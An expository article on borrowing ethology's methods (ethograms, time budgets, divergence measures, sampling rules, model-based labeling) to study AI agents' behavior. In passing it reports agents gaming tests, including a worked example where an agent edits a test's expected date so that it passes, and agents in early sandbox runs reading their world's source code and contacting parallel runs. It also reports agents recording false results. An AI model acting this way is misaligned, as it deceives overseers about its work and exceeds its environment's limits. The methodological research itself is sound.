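# Ethological methods for quantifying the behavioral repertoires of AI agents

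## Ethograms, agents and the comparison at issue

Ethology is the branch of zoology that studies animal behavior, chiefly by watching animals and recording what they do. It took its modern form in the 1930s through the work of Konrad Lorenz, Nikolaas Tinbergen and Karl von Frisch, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1973. An ethologist studying an unfamiliar species first lists its behaviors, then counts them, times them and records which behaviors follow which. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups began to study AI agents in much the same way. AI agents are systems in which a language model works through many steps on its own, sometimes for hours or days, and they leave long records of what they did.

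### From a list of behaviors to numbers

An ethogram is a list of defined behaviors with rules for recognizing each one. For example, *Structural analyses in the study of behavior* (Casarrubea, Leca and colleagues, 2022) defines "rearing" in a rodent as lifting itself onto its hind legs without leaning on anything, and "climbing" as resting its upper body against a wall. The definitions describe movements, not purposes, because the same movement can serve different ends (a wagging tail means different things in dogs and cats). Choosing the categories is a separate problem. Once they are chosen, an observer goes through a video and records each behavior and its start time.

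Casarrubea and colleagues publish the behavioral record of one mouse, which produced 304 events of eight kinds during ten minutes in an open arena.

| Behavior | Events | Share of events | Seconds | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immobile sniffing | 136 | 44.7% | 329.25 | 54.9% |
| Walking | 114 | 37.5% | 181.57 | 30.3% |
| Climbing | 33 | 10.9% | 50.93 | 8.5% |
| Rearing | 9 | 3.0% | 7.63 | 1.3% |
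| Face grooming | 4 | 1.3% | 11.70 | 2.0% |
| Paw licking | 4 | 1.3% | 8.67 | 1.4% |
| Body grooming | 2 | 0.7% | 7.50 | 1.3% |
| Immobility | 2 | 0.7% | 2.75 | 0.5% |

The last column is a time budget, the share of time the animal spends on each behavior. It differs from the share of events because sniffing bouts lasted 2.4 seconds on average and walking bouts 1.6.

The eight behaviors also give a first, limited view of the mouse's repertoire, meaning the set of behaviors it shows under stated conditions. The video lasted only ten minutes, and two of the eight behaviors occurred only twice, so a shorter video could easily have missed them and a longer one might have shown a ninth.

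The count of eight behaviors is a poor measure of variety here because two of them make up more than four fifths of the events. A diversity score also accounts for each behavior's share of the events. The most familiar is Shannon entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of behavior i. For this mouse, H is 1.81 bits. Raising 2 to that power gives 3.5, a kind of figure ecologists call a Hill number. The record is therefore about as varied as one with three and a half equally common behaviors.

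None of this uses the order of events. To study order, an ethologist builds a transition matrix, a table giving, for each behavior, the probability that each behavior comes next. Casarrubea and colleagues compare counts without such relations to bricks without a wall, but they do not dismiss counts. Counts can show that a rodent walks more on diazepam, which reduces anxiety, and less on a drug that provokes anxiety. The researchers base their case for sequences on links between behaviors that counts miss. For example, rats in an arena with holes in the floor sniff the edge of a hole and dip their heads into it. The two movements look nothing alike, but untreated rats perform them in succession so often that they form a stable cluster, and drugs that act on anxiety alter this cluster.

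### Agents and their records

A language model alone takes in text and produces text. To act, it needs surrounding software, which engineers call a harness. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic language model as a model plus a harness. The harness builds each prompt, processes the model's answer, calls tools, tracks state, and repeats the cycle until the task is over. If the model outputs a request to open a file, the harness opens the file, adds its contents to the next prompt, and calls the model again.

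An agent is a model together with the harness it runs in, and its behavior depends on both. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 made 37 percent of its recognized file edits with a built-in editing tool in a generic harness, and 92 percent in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. An observer who knew only the model's name might attribute the difference to chance or temperament.

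A harness supplies, among other things, the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any task or conversation. Developers usually put a persona there too, a character or disposition that the agent is meant to have. In its simplest condition, *THEATRON* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether personas persist through long series of market decisions, puts a description of the character in the system prompt and adds nothing else.

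A persona can change how an agent sounds much more than what it does. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) compares two characters on the same underlying build, one skeptical and the other warm and earnest. When asked about giving a friend honest feedback on a weak novel draft, their voices clearly differed, but they gave similar advice. When asked about a coworker who kept taking credit for the user's work, both recommended a calm, direct conversation in nearly the same words. Two characters and two questions are thin evidence, but they are enough to doubt that a distinctive voice indicates distinctive behavior.

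A run is one execution of an agent from a given starting state, and its trajectory is the complete, ordered record of messages, reasoning, tool calls and results. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) show that such a record can closely resemble an ethologist's field record. They put thirteen copies of one agent on a simulated island, each alone and with no assigned task, and let each run for thirty hours from an identical start. For every run they kept the world states, the session transcripts and the agent's memory files, which together allow a full replay. They watched replays, listed recurring activities, and had a language model label the transcripts with them. The agents stacked blocks, climbed, laid patterns on the ground, staged simplified sports, ran small experiments and sometimes did nothing. Their repertoires differed despite the identical starts.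 For example, Agent 12 never stepped onto a raised platform and spent most of its run laying patterns.

The setup also included a file, similar to a persona, that described the agent as curious and easily bored. The team ran five more agents without that file and with a shorter system prompt.

Such records have advantages over most observations of animals and people. Zhao, Gao and colleagues point out in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) that observations of human behavior are sparse and people act differently when watched, whereas trajectories exist in bulk and researchers can replay them. Trajectories also contain the agent's reasoning in English, which ethologists can't get from animals. Researchers differ in whether they use this reasoning. Cloos and colleagues treat it as part of the behavior, while Badertdinov and Golubev set it aside and describe only observable actions.

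### How the idea reached AI

The call for a behavioral science of machines predates agents of this kind. In *Machine behaviour*, Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019) observed that the people who study AI systems are mostly their builders, who mostly check whether a system fulfills its intended function. They proposed a separate field that would treat machines as "a new class of actors" and study them empirically, as ethologists study animals. Quanta Magazine's *Iyad Rahwan Is the Anthropologist of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes how Rahwan gathered 22 colleagues for the paper from fields including robotics and anthropology. The paper's framework comes from Tinbergen's four questions about any behavior: what it is for, what mechanism produces it, how it develops in the individual, and how it evolved.

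The proposal was later extended to language models. Feuillade-Montixi (2023), in *Studying The Alien Mind*, argued for studying them from the top down, through their behavior, and drew on the history of animal research to recommend open-ended field observation alongside controlled experiments. A series of posts titled *Large Language Model Ethology* set out a research agenda, but it remained a sketch. Its stated aim was to draw attention to the approach and suggest avenues for research, not to lay rigorous foundations. Its author withheld about 80 percent of the planned posts out of dissatisfaction, but later promised more.

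Research programs in 2025 and 2026 have had far more data. Zhao and colleagues collected 345,667 trajectories, and Badertdinov and Golubev collected 143,209. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, acknowledge their debt to Rahwan and colleagues and shift the question from what models can do in principle to what agents do in practice. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, draw a shared vocabulary of 10 actions and 46 sub-actions from descriptions in the research literature and apply it to trajectories.

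Much of this work stems from dissatisfaction with the success rate, the share of tasks that an agent completes. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, describe two imaginary agents that each fix a bug so that the code passes every test. They score the same, although one writes the failing cases into the code as special exceptions and the other repairs the underlying fault. Cherep and colleagues define a metric M as failing to identify a property φ, such as robustness, if two agents can have the same M but different φ. In that case, someone has to look at the agents' actions.

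The example is invented, but Badertdinov and Golubev have measured how common the situation is. Among agents that attempt real software repairs, they found 60 pairs that shared a harness, used different models and had success rates within one percentage point of each other. They compared each pair on six measures of workflow, including the number of actions, the share of actions spent exploring, and the number of test runs. All 60 pairs differed on at least two measures. As a control, they split repeated runs of a single agent into halves, and the halves differed on two or more measures in only 6.4 percent of splits. Agents with equal success rates may have solved different tasks, so they also present selected cases in which both agents solved the same task in all five runs and still worked very differently. These cases are weaker evidence than the main comparison but support the same conclusion.

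Personality questionnaires, the other common instrument, don't measure conduct either, but for a different reason. They collect a model's answers about itself, which are only weakly related to how agents built on the model behave.

### The baseline: one number for two prompts

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new system prompt changes how an agent acts. The simplest method based on actions is to run the agent under both prompts, label every step, and divide the count of each label by the total number of steps under that prompt. This gives two distributions, p and q, each a list of shares that add up to 1. A divergence measures how far apart two such distributions are.

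The Kullback–Leibler divergence is

KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / qᵢ).

With logarithms to base 2, KL(p‖q) is the average number of extra bits per step needed to record behavior that follows p in a code designed for q. The measure is awkward because KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p) generally differ, and because KL(p‖q) is infinite if some behavior occurs under the first prompt but never under the second. Infinite values are a practical problem when a rare behavior may occur only twice in 304 events.

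The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both by comparing each distribution with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m).

The divergence is symmetric and ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1 bit, for distributions with no behavior in common. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) uses it to score a language-model agent's robustness to framing. The benchmark presents the agent with one strategic game under several framings, takes the largest divergence between any two of the resulting action distributions, scales it to between 0 and 1, and subtracts it from 1.

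Take an agent whose steps fall into four kinds: reading files, editing files, running tests and searching. Under the first prompt the shares are (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), and under the second (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1). The average m is (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1). Testing and searching contribute nothing, since their shares are the same throughout, so

KL(p‖m) = 0.7 log₂(0.7/0.4) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.565 − 0.200 = 0.365.

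KL(q‖m) has the same value by symmetry, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.37 bits, while KL(p‖q) is about 1.68 bits. Whether 0.37 is large depends on how much the agent varies between runs with the same prompt. *THEATRON* therefore requires that runs with a persona differ from runs without one by more than this variation.

Even if the 0.37-bit divergence is real, very different changes could produce it. Here the agent has swapped reading for editing, and its behavior is exactly as varied as before. The divergence would also be about 0.37 bits if the first prompt produced equal shares of all four behaviors and the second produced 92 percent reading, with the rest evenly divided. But the agent would then have gone from four equally common behaviors to the equivalent of 1.4. Entropy distinguishes the two cases, and *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) proposes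 it for this kind of monitoring, applied to an agent's choice of tools and to its whole paths through a task. The paper cautions that low entropy may reflect sensible specialization and high entropy an inability to pick the right tool.

The divergence does not depend on the order or timing of behaviors. An agent that runs a test after every edit can have the same shares as one that makes all its edits first and tests at the end, in which case the divergence between them is zero. It is also zero between an agent that keeps to (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) throughout a thirty-hour run and one that reaches the same overall shares by mostly reading for fifteen hours and mostly editing for the next fifteen.

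Cases like these are easy to construct, but real agents might seldom differ in order without also differing in their shares. The single number would then capture most of the difference between them with much less effort. The question is what measures of order, timing and diversity add to that number when the agents are real, the runs are long and the samples are finite.

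## Defining the behaviors

Every measure of a repertoire, including a divergence, is calculated from labels. If two prompts lead an agent to act differently but both actions get the same label, no calculation from the labels can recover the difference. Whoever builds an ethogram has to decide how much of the record each label covers, what it excludes, how specific it is, and whether it names an action or a purpose.

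### What counts as one behavior

Van Duijn and colleagues treat the output of a text-only model as its behavior. For an agent, they also include the actions it performs along the way, such as searching the web or running code. An agent's trajectory is already divided into messages and tool calls, so an observer has several ready-made units to choose from, and researchers have chosen very different ones.

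Badertdinov and Golubev label single tool calls. Calls are easy to find in a log, but one call can hold several operations. For example, a single shell command may edit a file and then run the tests. Zhao and colleagues start from the step, which they define as one model output with its reasoning, message and tool calls. Since a step often contains more than one behavior, a labeling model picks out up to three short quotes from each step and labels those. In their sample, 947,383 steps gave 1,862,737 quotes, about two per step. On the simulated island, Cloos and colleagues label activities that last at least five minutes. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gives one label to each whole run.

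The choice of unit can change the numbers even when the agent's behavior has hardly changed. Suppose an agent reads six files and makes two edits. If it opens each file in a separate call, reading makes up 75 percent of its calls. If another prompt leads it to open all six with one command, reading makes up 33 percent. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions of calls is 0.13 bits, although the agent read the same files and made the same edits. Badertdinov and Golubev found a similar difference between real agents. In one generic harness, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 took 24.4 actions per run and GPT-5.6 Sol took 12.8, partly because it packed more into each command.

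What counts as a step, or turn, also varies across harnesses. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares coding agents built on 43 harnesses. Most call the model in a loop, so a turn is one call. Others take the model through fixed stages, such as finding the fault and writing the repair, so a turn is one stage. The paper therefore avoids comparing absolute numbers of turns between the two designs.

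### Overlap, gaps and duration

The ethograms that researchers use in experiments are usually exclusive and exhaustive, according to Stanford Medicine's *About Ethograms*, a guide for people who study mice. In an exclusive ethogram, an observer can record the animal as doing only one thing at a time, so the definition of a behavior often has to exclude similar behaviors. For example, a mouse that is still and alert looks much like a sleeping one, so each definition has to rule out the other. In an exhaustive ethogram, every behavior has a category, even if that category is "other".

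Computing a divergence requires exclusive categories, because the shares in each distribution have to add up to 1. Zhao and colleagues instead represent a trajectory as a series of sets of labels, so a step can count as both planning and executing. This lets them measure how often two behaviors occur together, which is impossible with an exclusive ethogram. But the shares of steps then add up to more than 1, so anyone who wants to compute a divergence has to count quotes instead of steps.

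Cloos and colleagues make their activity labels mutually exclusive by giving priority to the most specific one, so a column of ten or more blocks is a "tall tower" and not also a "tower". Each of their five categories of activity has its own "other" label. Three further categories cover time without activity in the world: editing memory or workspace files, resting, and being unavailable because the model's provider has failed. The last two look the same on the island because nothing moves in either case, but they differ in the transcript. A resting agent answers each automatic request to continue with something like a single dot, while a failure leaves an error message.

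The share of actions left in "other" shows how well a list of behaviors fits. Ma and colleagues could not classify 0.4 percent of the median agent's actions, but for one agent the figure was 65 percent, and they excluded it from comparisons of action shares. When comparing prompts, it's worth checking whether "other" grows under one of them, because that prompt may have produced behavior that the list lacks.

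A teaching video from the University of Edinburgh, which draws on Martin and Bateson's textbook *Measuring Behaviour*, places events and states at opposite ends of a continuum of duration. Events are so short relative to the time spent watching that observers count them, while states last long enough to time. Five minutes of juggling would take up half of a ten-minute run but very little of a thirty-hour one.

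The five-minute minimum on the island makes every activity a state, because the labeling model merges anything shorter into a neighboring activity. This gives clean timelines but leaves out brief attempts at something new, however often the agent repeats them. For example, several agents discovered that they could send a block higher by throwing it in mid-jump. The throw takes seconds, so it can appear in a timeline only if an agent keeps at it for five minutes.

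### How fine to cut

Most behaviors consist of smaller ones, and there is no natural level at which to stop dividing them. *Naming, describing, and quantifying behaviour*, a course exercise, notes that categories can contain other categories, as grooming includes rubbing the head. Stanford Medicine's *Grouping Behaviors* holds that there is no single right way to group a species' full list of behaviors, but that some groupings are wrong for a particular question. For example, mice sleeping in a heap belong with other sleep in a time budget, but with social behavior in a study of sociability.

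The Stanford guide distinguishes a species ethogram, which lists everything the species is known to do, from an experimental ethogram, which lists only the behaviors relevant to the hypothesis. The same distinction is useful for AI agents. For example, a researcher testing whether a prompt makes a coding agent more careful needs several categories for checking work and perhaps only one for reading.

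Researchers can also record detail as separate attributes instead of nested categories. Badertdinov and Golubev assign each call to one of ten operations, such as searching, reading a file, changing a file or running tests. They separately record whether the target is a test file, what kind of change the agent made, and whether it opened a file afresh or continued reading. A researcher can later combine or ignore some of these attributes without relabeling the trajectories. However, labelers agree less often on finer labels.

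### Where the list comes from

A list can come from watching agents or from ideas about what agents do. Cloos and colleagues took theirs from replays of the island runs:

| Category | Activities |
|---|---|
| Building | tower, tall tower, stairs, pyramid, structure, other |
| Ground pattern | drawing, mandala, constellation, spiral, letter, other |
| Sport | basketball, bowling, ring tossing, juggling, other |
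| Climbing | ascent of the Spire (the highest point), ascent of the Peak, other |
| Experiment | jump-and-move, jump-before-throw, jump-before-place, rock shattering, other |

A list made this way includes behaviors that nobody would have thought of beforehand, but it reflects what the observers happened to see and find interesting. The list has 25 labels for activity in the world and only one for work on files. Agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 spent more of their time on files and at rest than those built on Claude Opus 4.7, and Cloos and colleagues describe the GPT-5.5 agents' range of activities as much narrower. That may well be true of what they did on the island, but the list can't show whether their behavior was narrower overall, because an agent that wrote ten different kinds of program in its workspace would get the same label for all of them.

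The environment also limits which behaviors can be listed, as an enclosure does for animals. In early runs without a sealed environment, agents read the source code of their world, found and interacted with parallel runs, and wrote notes about what the experimenters might be testing. The researchers then prevented these behaviors, so the final ethogram has no labels for them.

Gao and colleagues based the first version of Act-ONOMY, the shared vocabulary they first released in May 2026, on an existing theoretical framework for designing language agents. From it they took 6 actions, 17 sub-actions and 53 leaf categories, the most specific level. They then collected sentences in which researchers describe what their agents do. A language model matched each sentence to a category or proposed a new one, and six of the authors reviewed every suggestion. They kept 565 descriptions from 20 papers.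 The list grew to 146 leaf categories, which they merged into the current 120. The 10 actions at the top are grounding (exchanging information with users, other agents or the environment), retrieval, reasoning, planning, evaluating, deciding, executing, reflecting, learning and memory.

Gao and colleagues tested the list on sentences from seven papers they had set aside. No new actions appeared, and the few new sub-actions were minor variants of existing ones. This is good evidence that the upper levels cover what researchers write about agents. It is less certain that they cover what agents do, because, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, papers may emphasize what an agent is designed to do and omit behavior that appears only in its logs. Their figures hint at such a gap. Reflecting accounts for 10.8 percent of 3,455 descriptions from a larger set of papers, but only 0.8 to 4.7 percent of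 the labels in trajectories from three agents. The comparison is rough because the papers and the trajectories concern different agents. Some leaf categories also have odd origins. For example, the category for overriding another agent's decision is based on a sentence about a human clinician overruling an AI's choice of treatment.

Szeider's study from 2025 shows what happens when the unit is the whole run. Szeider gave six models three runs each, with a system prompt that included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want." An agent could store and retrieve memories and send messages to an operator, who replied but did not start conversations. Each run lasted ten cycles, and the agent's closing note in one cycle became its input for the next. Reading the records, Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three groups:

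- Systematic production (7 runs): the agent set itself a project and worked through it. One designed an algorithm based on ant trails, wrote code for it and looked for bugs.
- Methodological self-inquiry (4 runs): the agent ran experiments on itself. One predicted its own first action in the next cycle and got it wrong.
- Recursive conceptualization (7 runs): the agent built philosophical accounts of its own nature.

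All six runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 fell into the production group, and all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 fell into the conceptualization group. Grok 4 appeared once in each group. Szeider calls the consistent models deterministic, but three runs per model are too few to show that. A model that followed its usual pattern 80% of the time would still follow it in all three runs about half the time.

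With only one label per run, researchers cannot compute a time budget or study the order of behaviors. The groups also overlap. In one run classified as conceptualization, Opus conducted experiments on forgetting, and in one classified as production, Grok built a simulation of emotions with, in Szeider's words, "philosophical undertones". Labeling each cycle could show whether the agents alternated between two kinds of activity in such runs or mixed them throughout. The agents could do little besides write, so nearly everything they did was text. The island agents also had no assigned task, but they had bodies, and many built towers.

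### Naming the action or the purpose

Ethologists also prefer to name behaviors after movements rather than purposes, so a lizard performs a "head bob" and not a "threat". If the name already contains the purpose, nobody can use the data to find out what the purpose is. Applying this rule literally to agents gives strange results, because the nearest thing to a movement is the exact command, which depends heavily on the harness, as it did for Claude Opus 4.7's file edits. If the ethogram had separate categories for edits made with a built-in tool and edits made through the shell, a change of harness would look like a change in the agent's habits.

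Ma and colleagues avoid this by classifying actions "by intent, regardless of implementation form". Running a standard text-search command and calling a harness's own code-search tool both count as exploration. Despite the word "intent", this takes very little guesswork, since anyone can confirm from the log that both actions search the code. For agents, then, the counterpart of an animal's movement is the direct effect of an action. "Reads a file" and "changes a test file" describe direct effects, while "looks for the cause of the bug" and "cheats" describe purposes.

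Their results give a good reason to keep judgments out of the names of behaviors. Across the 126 combinations of model and harness they examined, runs with more errors were less likely to succeed in 47 and more likely to succeed in 48. An observer who labeled repeated errors "floundering" would have assumed that errors are a sign of failure, which was often wrong.

Some people who study animals disagree with the rule that behaviors should be defined by action rather than function. The Stanford guide says that the best ethograms are normally functional, with categories that reflect distinctions meaningful to the animal. The two positions can be reconciled by writing definitions that describe actions and grouping them under headings that refer to functions. For example, "changes a test file" could go under "verification", and a researcher who doubts that heading could move it to another.

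Behavior labels cause problems when they imply a purpose. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of agents living together in a simulated world, uses a language model to tag the agents' logs with terms including predation, foraging and aggression. The model then checks its tags against the raw log. This check can catch a tag applied to the wrong event, but it can't show whether "aggression" is the wrong word for the events it covers.

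### Using what the agent writes

The case for using an agent's written reasoning is strongest when its actions alone are ambiguous. In one trajectory that Gao and colleagues examined, a coding agent wrote that it would be prudent to test its changes, noted that it could not run the necessary server, and submitted the work anyway. The submission itself looks ordinary, and only the text shows that the agent had recognized the need for a test. Gao and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 32 runs and found it in 4 of the 16 that failed and 1 of the 16 that succeeded, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The pattern is still worth counting, but an ethogram based only on actions cannot record it.

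Cloos and colleagues use the term "experiment" for episodes in which an agent states a hypothesis, tests it systematically and records a discovery. Without the agent's text, such an episode might look like an agent just throwing blocks around. The agents' text also matched their actions in at least one case the researchers could check. Eight agents recorded reaching the top of the Spire, and the replays show all eight there.

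Agents sometimes write things that are false. One agent on the island celebrated a fifty-cycle juggling marathon. It later reviewed the record, found that the cycles had been too short for real catches, cancelled the result and started again. A labeler who relied on the first account would have recorded fifty catches that never happened. Another agent recorded as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing, while other agents were climbing by jumping.

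Labels that depend on what an agent says can also bias comparisons between system prompts. A prompt can make an agent more talkative, or tell it to sound curious, without changing what it does. If an action counts as an experiment only when the agent states a hypothesis, a more talkative agent will appear to run more experiments. Some harnesses don't expose the model's reasoning, so a label that requires it can't be applied everywhere.

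The most familiar objection in ethology to defining behaviors by their purpose is that it is anthropomorphic, meaning that the observer assumes a human state of mind and then finds evidence of it. A 2018 animal-behavior reading list from Reed College covers this old dispute. It includes a 2007 paper by C. D. L. Wynne whose title calls anthropomorphism "still not a scientific approach to behavior", and a question asking students for an argument in its favor. Anthropomorphism is more tempting with AI agents, because models learn from human writing and will produce human-sounding reasons whatever is going on inside them.

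One reply is that a label need not imply a mental state. Szeider describes the three groups as "analytical categories for behavioral clusters" and attributes the behavior to training on human text. Cloos and colleagues define play by observable features, such as self-made rules and repetition with variation, and leave open whether the agents enjoy anything. This reply works if someone who rejects the mental vocabulary could still apply the definition. Such a person could apply "repeats an activity with variation", but might not be able to apply "treats autonomy as a project management challenge", which is part of Szeider's description of the production group.

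Szeider's data also show how unstable judgments about inner states can be. When the six models rated how much experience the agents had, on a scale from 1 to 10, scores for the same records ranged from 1 to 9 depending on the model.

A written statement is itself a behavior. An observer can record "states a hypothesis" from the transcript without assuming that the agent believes the hypothesis. The reasonable course is to label statements and actions separately and not treat either as a substitute for the other. Cloos and colleagues come close to this when scoring play. Their instructions allow the labeling model to use speech and memory to interpret an activity, but only movements or handling of objects with an observable result can establish that a play episode took place.

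Their timelines similarly classify the concrete behavior rather than the motive, but the category "experiment" causes confusion. It includes jump-before-throw, defined only as combining a jump and a throw for extra range or angle. An agent that had mastered the technique and used it for ten minutes to reach a target would be recorded as experimenting, even though it was not testing a hypothesis. A separate analysis of the agents' memory files lists the same four behaviors under "technique", which fits them better.

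### One trajectory at two levels

Suppose a coding agent has to fix a function that reads dates incorrectly. Under its first system prompt, it takes ten actions, each in a separate tool call. The coarse ethogram has three categories and the fine one has eight.

| Step | Action | Coarse label | Fine label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the project's files | Explore | List files |
| 2 | Searches for the function's name | Explore | Search text |
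| 3 | Opens the file with the function | Explore | Read source file |
| 4 | Opens the file with its tests | Explore | Read test file |
| 5 | Changes the function | Edit | Edit source file |
| 6 | Runs the function's tests; one fails | Test | Run selected tests |
| 7 | Opens the function's file again | Explore | Read source file |
| 8 | Changes the function again | Edit | Edit source file |
| 9 | Runs the function's tests; all pass | Test | Run selected tests |
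| 10 | Runs every test in the project | Test | Run all tests |

The second system prompt tells the agent to get the tests passing. The first six steps are the same. At step 7 the agent opens the test file instead of the source file, at step 8 it changes the date that the failing test expects, and at step 10 it reruns only the selected tests instead of the full test suite.

At the coarse level, the two runs are identical. Each has five steps of exploring, two of editing and three of testing, in the same order. The divergence is zero, and since the transition matrices are identical too, measuring order doesn't help. At the fine level, the two runs have these counts:

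| Fine label | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| List files | 1 | 1 |
| Search text | 1 | 1 |
| Read source file | 2 | 1 |
| Read test file | 1 | 2 |
| Edit source file | 2 | 1 |
| Edit test file | 0 | 1 |
| Run selected tests | 2 | 3 |
| Run all tests | 1 | 0 |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is now 0.14 bits. Merging categories never increases this divergence, and here it reduces it to zero.

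Even the fine labels don't record whether the change to the test was legitimate. "Edit test file" covers both correcting a test that expected February 30 and changing a correct test to hide a mistake. This is appropriate, because researchers can use the label to find the edit and then read the trajectory to see which it was.

Fine categories can also obscure a difference, by scattering it. Imagine 100 steps under each prompt, with testing rising from 30 steps to 45. If the fine ethogram divides testing into five equally common kinds, each rises from 6 to 9, and none of those changes would attract attention. Meanwhile chance differences accumulate. When two prompts have no effect and each sample contains n independent labels, the expected Jensen–Shannon divergence is roughly

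(K − 1) / (4n ln 2) bits,

where K is the number of categories and none of them is very rare. Going from 3 categories to the 46 sub-actions of Act-ONOMY multiplies this by more than 22. Steps within a run influence one another, so the real figure is often larger.

A researcher can label behaviors in fine categories and merge them afterwards, which allows analysis at both levels. But the researcher has to decide how to merge the categories before anyone sees which runs came from which prompt, because with enough possible groupings, some will show a difference between prompts by chance.

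## Recording and labeling runs

An ethogram produces data only when someone applies it to a record. Bateson, in *Recording methods*, separates the decision of which subjects to watch and when from the decision of how to write down what they do. With AI agents, software logs everything, which settles most of the second decision. Researchers still have to choose which agents to watch and when, and the logs still have to be turned into labels. Several research groups now use language models for the labeling.

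### Sampling rules and their biases

In *Observational Study of Behavior*, Altmann (1974) reviewed the methods for sampling animal and human behavior and worked out which questions each method can answer.

In ad libitum sampling, observers write down whatever they notice, which favors conspicuous behavior. If the notes contain more aggression by males than by females, the males may be more aggressive, or their fights may be easier to see. Some researchers tried to correct for this by measuring how often each animal was visible. But a chase brings even animals that are usually hidden into view, so the correction can make the bias worse. The timing of observers' breaks can also bias the notes. Altmann describes a midday peak in social behavior among baboons that may have appeared because observers were more likely to take a break when nothing interesting was happening. She considers ad libitum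 notes useful for finding ideas and recording rare events, but not for comparing frequencies.

In focal sampling, the observer chooses one animal in advance, follows it for a set period and records every instance of the listed behaviors, along with the time the animal is in view. This gives counts, durations and order with relatively little bias, and is usually Altmann's first choice. It gives little information about what the rest of the group is doing meanwhile. It is also tiring, and two observers working together with about sixty categories of social behavior could manage little more than 15 minutes per hour.

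In scan sampling, the observer notes what each animal is doing at preset moments. The share of moments at which an animal is feeding estimates the share of time it spends feeding. Each scan takes time (45 to 60 seconds for one group of about 40 baboons), and an observer who lingers on some animals gives them extra weight. Scans also don't record the order of behaviors between one moment and the next.

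One-zero sampling divides the time into short intervals and records only whether a behavior occurred in each. Altmann has serious reservations about this method because the resulting percentage measures neither how often a behavior occurs nor how long it lasts. Suppose two agents have identical time budgets, each spending 60 of 600 steps running tests, and an observer divides each run into intervals of ten steps. If the first agent runs one test in every interval and the second does all its testing in six full intervals, the first scores 100 percent and the second 10 percent.

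Observers nevertheless agree well on one-zero scores. If a mother glances at her infant three times within an interval, two observers record the same score as long as each sees at least one glance. Altmann concludes that observers seem to agree more when these scores are worse measures of frequency or time.

Studies of agents often use one-zero scores without calling them that. Zhao and colleagues calculate how often a step containing one kind of behavior is followed by a step containing another, so a step with three instances of planning counts the same as a step with one. A chart of which agents built a tower at any point in thirty hours is also a one-zero score, with a single thirty-hour interval.

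### What a complete record leaves open

Most of these problems come from the limits of a human observer, and a good log removes them. Cloos and colleagues' island simulator saves the full state of the world every 60 clock ticks and records every change in between. To replay any moment, it loads the nearest earlier saved state and applies the changes up to that moment. An observer can follow all thirteen agents as closely as one, and can relabel the whole run with a new ethogram.

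Logs can be less complete than they look. Of the public run records that Zhao and colleagues collected, 18,294 contained a result but no trajectory. They also excluded 698 runs from one benchmark because the log recorded only the last phase.

Researchers must also choose which runs to label, since labeling costs money. Zhao and colleagues labeled 27,803 of their 345,667 trajectories. They took at most 30 from each combination of model, task and harness, and balanced successes against failures where they knew the outcomes. The cap keeps large collections from dominating, but a sample balanced by outcome doesn't show an agent's typical behavior. Suppose tests make up 30 percent of steps in successful runs and 10 percent in failed ones, and all runs are equally long. An agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time under one prompt and 50 percent under another spends 26 and 20 percent of its steps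 on tests. In balanced samples, both figures are 20 percent. Weighting each run by how common its outcome is restores the difference.

The minimum trajectory length is another choice that is easy to overlook. Zhao and colleagues dropped more than 40,000 trajectories with fewer than five events or fewer than five steps they could label. This is sensible for studying stable habits, but if one prompt makes the agent give up early, the filter could remove the main effect from a comparison of prompts.

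If one prompt's runs come mostly from bug fixes and the other's mostly from research questions, the time budgets will differ even if the prompts have no effect. The simplest remedy is to run both prompts on the same tasks and label the same number of runs for each.

If only part of a long run will be labeled, short samples scattered across it work well for a time budget, as scans do. Measuring transitions and bouts requires continuous labels. Picking a random step and labeling the whole bout around it overestimates the average bout length, because long bouts contain more steps and are more likely to be picked. If half of an agent's bouts last 1 step and half last 9, the mean is 5 steps, but the bouts sampled this way average 8.2. Altmann describes the same bias for sequences of social interaction and avoids it by sampling the points where sequences begin.

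Some parts of a run are best left out of the labeling. Five minutes before each hourly reset, the software on the island sent the agents a message to update their memory files. Cloos and colleagues instructed their labeling model to ignore what the agents did after that message, presumably because the agents were following an order.

The most tempting shortcut, reading whichever trajectories look interesting, is ad libitum sampling again. Searching the logs for striking words is a faster way of doing the same thing.

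### Labeling with a language model

The first step is to split the trajectory. The labeling model can receive units that are already cut, or it can find the boundaries itself. Zhao and colleagues give their model one step at a time and let it pick out the short quotes to label. Cloos and colleagues give theirs an hour of transcript and have it mark where each activity starts and ends. This suits activities that take many steps, but the model can then get the boundaries wrong as well as the labels.

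The model also needs context, because a command to open a file may be exploration early in a run and checking later. Zhao and colleagues supply the eight preceding steps and the current observation, which the model may read but not label. They don't supply later steps. A labeler given the later steps may reinterpret the earlier ones, for example by calling a search "confused" because the repair eventually failed.

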